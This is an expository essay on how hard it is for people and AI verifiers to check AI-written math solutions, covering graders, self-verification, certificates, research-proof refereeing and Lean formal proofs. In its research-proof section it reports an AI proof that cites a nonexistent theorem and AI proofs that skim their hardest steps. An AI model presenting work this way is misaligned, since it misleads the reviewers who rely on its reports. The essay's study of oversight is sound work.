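A verifier doesn't need to solve a problem itself if it has a reference solution to compare with. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built an automatic proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. They tested it on proofs by 14 models for 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad-style problems. The correlation between its grades and human grades was 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set.

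The difference is too small to show that harder proofs were harder to grade. With only 14 models, the 95% interval around 0.93 runs from about 0.79 to 0.98. Both correlations also use each model's average grade over 30 proofs, so errors on individual proofs can partly cancel out. If the grader were typically off by two points out of seven, in random directions, its average over 30 proofs would be off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. The grader could therefore rank the models well while often giving individual proofs the wrong grade.

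Luong and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 individual proofs of the advanced problems, without reference solutions or guidelines. The models had to grade each proof as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. These four groups were about equal in size, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%. The test had no proofs of basic problems for comparison, so these figures do not show whether the problems' difficulty caused the errors.

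Judging became very easy when the grader had an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human experts on 791 of 800 short answers to olympiad problems. The problems were still hard to solve, but the grader only had to check whether each answer was equivalent to the one in the key.

### When the verifier shares the solver's weaknesses

A model that judges its own work is likely to repeat its own mistakes. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini attempt 86 AIME problems eight times each. At least one attempt was correct on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a correct attempt on only 36 (41.9%). The gap between these two rates was wider for the stronger of the two generators in the study.

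That is weak evidence that the gap grows with ability, because it comes from only two generators. The results from outside verifiers are also based on very few problems. A stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 percentage points (three problems), and a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse (two problems).

Part of the gap is expected when correct attempts are rare, because wrong attempts then make up a larger share of what a verifier accepts, even if the verifier is no worse at judging each attempt.

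Lu and colleagues found broader evidence of shared weaknesses when they measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were and had each model judge the others' work. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers it accepted. For models from different families, verifier gain was also lower when their solutions were more similar.

One reason is that similar models are more likely to reach the same wrong answer, which raises *m* in the re-solving formula. For a verifier that solves 30% of the problems, raising *m* from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the TNR from 0.86 to 0.58. Problems with a tempting wrong answer could also raise *m* for models that are otherwise quite different.

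### What the comparisons hold fixed

A convincing test of difficulty would keep the generators and the length of solutions the same at every level, and would not use the judges' own results to decide which problems are hard. None of the main comparisons meets all of these conditions:

| Study | How difficulty varies | Same generators at each level? | Difficulty measured independently of the judges? |
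|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Four groups by models' pass rates | Only when they examined generators separately | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Nine datasets, by solver accuracy | Broadly | No, but they separate judges from the same and different families |
| Zou and colleagues | Share of wrong first answers | Yes | No |
| Luong and colleagues | Basic and advanced problems | Yes | Yes, but the grader had reference solutions |

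None of the four studies held solution length fixed. Zhou and colleagues have the strongest evidence that difficulty itself matters, because the true positive rate also fell on harder problems when they looked at individual generators separately. Their evidence on generator strength is stronger still, because they compared different generators' wrong solutions to the same problems.

Their problems include 500 from MATH, which also have assigned difficulty levels. The researchers could recalculate the TPR and TNR at each level from their existing verdicts, taking one generator at a time and comparing solutions of similar length. This would test whether verifiers also reject more correct solutions to problems that people consider hard.

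## How the form of a solution separates solving from checking

The same problem can be easy or hard to supervise depending on what the solver submits. For example, one HMMT question asks how many different whole numbers a 16 × 16 table can contain if no row or column has more than four different ones. A solver might submit only the answer, 49. Or they might submit a table containing 49 different numbers, a written proof that no table can contain more, or a proof that a computer can check. Ding and colleagues' scale gives the question a single score, 0.784, but the supervisor's work depends on which of these the solver submits.

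### A bare answer

With an answer key, a supervisor can check the number 49 in a second. Without one, they have to solve the problem.

A right answer may come from bad reasoning, and checking it against an answer key won't reveal the problem. For example, a solver could argue that all the rows share one number and each row adds three of its own, which makes 1 + 16 × 3 = 49. This is the right total, but the solver never explains why the rows should share a number. If the sixteen rows of four had no numbers in common, they would contain 64 different numbers, and the solver has not shown that the column rule excludes every total between 50 and 64.

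Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured how often solutions with right answers contain a process error, meaning a wrong step. They collected solutions by 12 open Qwen and Llama models and asked experts with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first wrong step in each. These are the results for solutions with right final answers:

| Source of the problems | Solutions with right answers | Solutions with a wrong step | Share |
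|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share was higher on harder problems for every model, and no model was much worse than the others. Harder problems also had longer solutions, averaging eight or nine steps instead of five, but the extra length explains little of the rise. At GSM8K's error rate per step, a nine-step solution would contain a mistake only about 6% of the time.

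The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may make fewer such errors. The figures still show that an answer key can be fully reliable for checking final answers without being a good way to check solutions. A supervisor who used the key to label whole solutions would have accepted all 259 flawed ones from Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues see this as a limitation of training that rewards a model only for right answers, because such training also rewards flawed reasoning that reaches them.

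### A construction that anyone can test

Suppose the solver submits a table in which three cells in each row and three in each column are nonzero. These 48 cells contain the numbers 1 to 48, and every other cell contains 0. Every row and column therefore has four different numbers, and the whole table has 49. A supervisor can confirm this by counting, regardless of how the solver found the table.

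The table is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets someone check a solution quickly without solving the problem again. But it shows only that 49 is possible, so someone still has to prove that 50 is impossible.

In complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems require, a type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

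A completed Sudoku grid is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution. The checker confirms that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. The rows, columns and boxes take 27 short checks, whether the puzzle took five minutes or five hours to solve.

Satisfiability problems have a similar gap between solving and checking. The task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that they meet every condition on a list, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, but testing one against 400 three-part conditions takes at most 1,200 look-ups. Computer scientists widely believe that no method can solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Sudoku and satisfiability problems can also have several right answers, so Lu and colleagues marked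 models' answers by the rules of each task instead of comparing them with a key.

The definition of NP promises a certificate for "yes" but not for "no". Consider these four conditions:

- *x* is true or *y* is true;
- *x* is true or *y* is false;
- *x* is false or *y* is true;
- *x* is false or *y* is false.

Each of the four possible settings breaks one condition, so the answer is "no", but the solver cannot prove this by presenting a single setting. A supervisor can try all four. With 100 variables, the solver would need an argument covering all 10³⁰ settings, and that argument might be extremely long. The claim that no table contains 50 numbers is also a "no", so a filled-in table cannot establish it.

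NP describes how the work of checking grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't show whether one olympiad problem is harder for a supervisor to check than another. Also, a certificate with a billion entries may be quick for a computer to check but useless to a person working by hand.

Many research results have no simple certificate. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026, or 21%, were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case. Most of the others were general proofs. Even a counterexample can be an infinite object, and then the solver has to prove that it has the right properties.

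### Learning to check without learning to solve

If checking can be so much easier than solving, a model might be able to learn one without the other. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that this is possible even for a verifier that seems badly suited to it. An implicit reward model is a language model that scores a response by how much likelier training has made it to write that response:

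score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

where β is a positive constant. Giving correct solutions higher scores means making the model likelier to write them, so one might expect a good verifier of this kind to become a good solver as well.

A model can distinguish correct responses from wrong ones perfectly and still have almost no chance of solving the problem. If we multiply the probability of every correct response by 10 and then scale all the probabilities down slightly so that they add up to 1, every correct response scores β × ln 10 higher than every wrong one. But a model that originally found a correct solution once in a trillion attempts now finds one at most ten times in a trillion.

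The theorem assumes that every response is either correct or wrong. It shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that training will find it. The adjustment I imagined, for instance, requires knowing in advance which responses are correct.

The researchers also tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. They trained a billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, it scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time but never produced a valid route itself.

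A model can learn to check a solution without solving the problem again, as many of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested seemed to do. But a route is itself the evidence that it works, and a short program could check it by looking up each link. It is much less clear whether a model could learn to judge a research proof that it could not have written.

### Written proofs

A written proof can show that 49 is the maximum. Suppose a table contained 50 different numbers. Sixteen rows with three numbers each could contain only 48, so some row, A, has four. The other 15 rows must contain the remaining 46, and 15 × 3 is only 45, so some row, B, has four numbers that are not in A. Every column crosses both A and B, so it already contains two different numbers and has room for two more. The 16 columns can therefore add at most 32 numbers to the eight in A and B, for a total of at most 40,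 which contradicts the assumption of 50.

A reader can check this in a few minutes, but has to follow the reasoning instead of just counting. The experts who worked for Zheng and colleagues found this difficult on competition problems. They only had to find wrong steps, but when they were unsure how to solve a problem, they hesitated and labeled more slowly and less reliably, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

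Even with this help, the experts disagreed more on harder problems. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed. This table shows how often the first three agreed on the solutions that remained:

| Source of the problems | Solutions judged correct | Solutions judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
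| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that people find solutions to harder problems harder to judge. The figures for wrong solutions are lower partly because the experts also had to agree on the first wrong step, so the figures for correct solutions are easier to interpret. If experts dissent independently, those figures imply that each expert dissented about 1.4% of the time on GSM8K and 7% on Omni-MATH. Correct solutions averaged 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH, and if every step were equally hard to judge, the extra steps would raise a 1.4% rate only to about 2%.

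The four sources differ in topic as well as difficulty, so difficulty may not explain the whole decline. A dissenting expert may also have been right. The experts approved a solution with a wrong final answer in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems.

### Research proofs and their referees

At research level, specialists can often check a proof much faster than anyone could find it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Every known proof was at most eight pages long. One had taken several days to find, another four to five weeks, and another four to five months.

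The systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 specialists refereed them at a two-day meeting. Each solution had two or three referees, so a referee spent less than a day on each one on average. The gap between solving and checking would probably be smaller for an open problem, because some of the referees' reports compare a solution with the author's proof, and an open problem has no known proof.

The most successful system was ProofCouncil, built mainly from copies of GPT-5.5 Pro (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, *ProofCouncil*, 2026). One copy writes and revises a proof while another criticises it, and a fresh critic has to approve the final version. Referees judged its solutions to six of the ten problems correct, with at most minor revisions needed. Several mathematicians found its proofs dense and said that people outside the relevant subfield would need an expanded version. A supervisor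 therefore needs more expertise to check a dense proof, even when the proof is correct.

The way a solution is written can affect how easy it is to follow, even when the argument stays much the same. Two other systems solved the first problem in similar ways. The referees found one solution so pedantic that it was sometimes hard to follow, and considered the other perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human solution.

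Other proofs were hard to check because of where their errors were. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and skimmed over the hardest ones. One solution to a geometry problem quoted a theorem that would have settled the question immediately and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. The rest of the proof followed from the quotation, so a reader who trusted the quotation would have found nothing wrong, though all three referees noticed the error.

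ProofCouncil's own critic was less reliable. It accepted a wrong proof that relied on a claim its references did not support, and it rejected every version of another proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. Schmitt and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to judge the wrong proof, and it recommended minor revisions at first, then major revisions after seeing the human solution. This is only one case, but it suggests that a model can identify a weak point and still underestimate how serious it is.

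The referees did not always agree either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took test cases from these 39 solutions, but left out one system that made many errors and kept only the solutions on which referees agreed. This left 16 solutions. The excluded system accounts for about ten of the 23 removed, so referees disagreed on roughly 13 of the other 29. Some of these disagreements may have been minor, such as whether a proof was flawless or needed small corrections.

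Systems have since become better at solving such problems, but their proofs remain hard to read. First Proof (2026) reported in October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, but a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems for $36, while 30 experts needed two days to grade the five systems in the test. Systems lost points for wrong answers, to encourage them to submit nothing when they had no solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this penalty makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

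### Proofs that a computer checks

A Lean proof removes the need for most of this reading. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An author cannot skip a step by calling it standard or by citing a theorem that does not exist. They could add the missing theorem as an axiom (an unproved assumption), but a checker can list every axiom a proof uses. A formal proof can also certify a negative answer, such as the claim that no table contains 50 numbers.

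The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, shows how far apart solving and checking can be. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified within a day that it met four criteria, which Torres traces to questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before its release:

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
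4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a fault in Lean.

Computers did nearly all the work for the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the intended formal statement. Several programs, written in different languages, then checked the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland reports that one program checked everything in 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 processor threads.

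Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate set of checks and found no errors and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On November 25, lsernau published a much shorter version, *grh-lean*, on GitHub. It has about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original, and Rubinstein confirmed it too. A computer can check either version, but even the shorter one would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines per page.

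A conventional proof of the same hypothesis would have been much harder to confirm. Torres describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also appeared in November. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. One fatal gap is enough to reject a proof, but somebody would have had to check all 940 pages to accept this one.

### What the formal statement means

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wrote the table problem in Lean and forgot the rule about columns. The maximum would then be 16 × 4 = 64, and Lean's kernel would accept a correct proof of it, even though 64 is the wrong answer to the original problem.

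The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The statement is that wherever the function equals zero, the input has real part 1/2, unless the input is 1 or a negative even number. A reader has to know why these exceptions are there. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, so the statement would be false if it didn't exclude them. The function normally has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

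That one line also depends on many definitions. In Sutherland's files, the five theorems the project set out to prove depend on 51,692 entries from Lean's mathematical library, compared with about 1.47 million entries in the whole proof. But experts had already vetted the statement.

New problems often lack this advantage. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that for ten results OpenAI announced in the summer, a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that nobody is currently responsible for this check. It requires knowledge of both the subject and the formal language, and it differs from refereeing a proof. The paper proposes labelling results by how thoroughly someone has checked the statement, from "kernel checked only" to a published argument that the formal and informal versions match.

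It also calls this the only step that nobody can automate, which may be too strong. Programs can compare two formal statements, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, but somebody must first supply a statement that experts trust.

Misreadings happen without Lean too. Schmitt and colleagues had ProofCouncil attempt 30 open problems from researchers and received reviews of 21 results. No reviewer found a false proof among the results that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two results solved easier versions of their problems. The critic was unlikely to catch these misreadings because it shared the author's reading of the question.

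A formal proof may also cover only part of a result. ProofCouncil improved the known bounds for a problem posed by Paul Erdős, about how few different values one can get by dividing each number in a set of *n* numbers by its greatest common divisor with each of the others. The minimum grows roughly like √*n*. A Lean proof confirms this rate of growth, but a more precise upper bound still depends on the written proof. A supervisor who saw only that the result had "a Lean proof" could easily assume that Lean had checked the more precise bound too.

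### Understanding a proof that is known to be correct

The checks on the Riemann hypothesis established that it is true, but not why. That is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but not for someone who wants to extend or teach the method. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas.

Rubinstein began a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The first version, dated November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet fully prove any of them.
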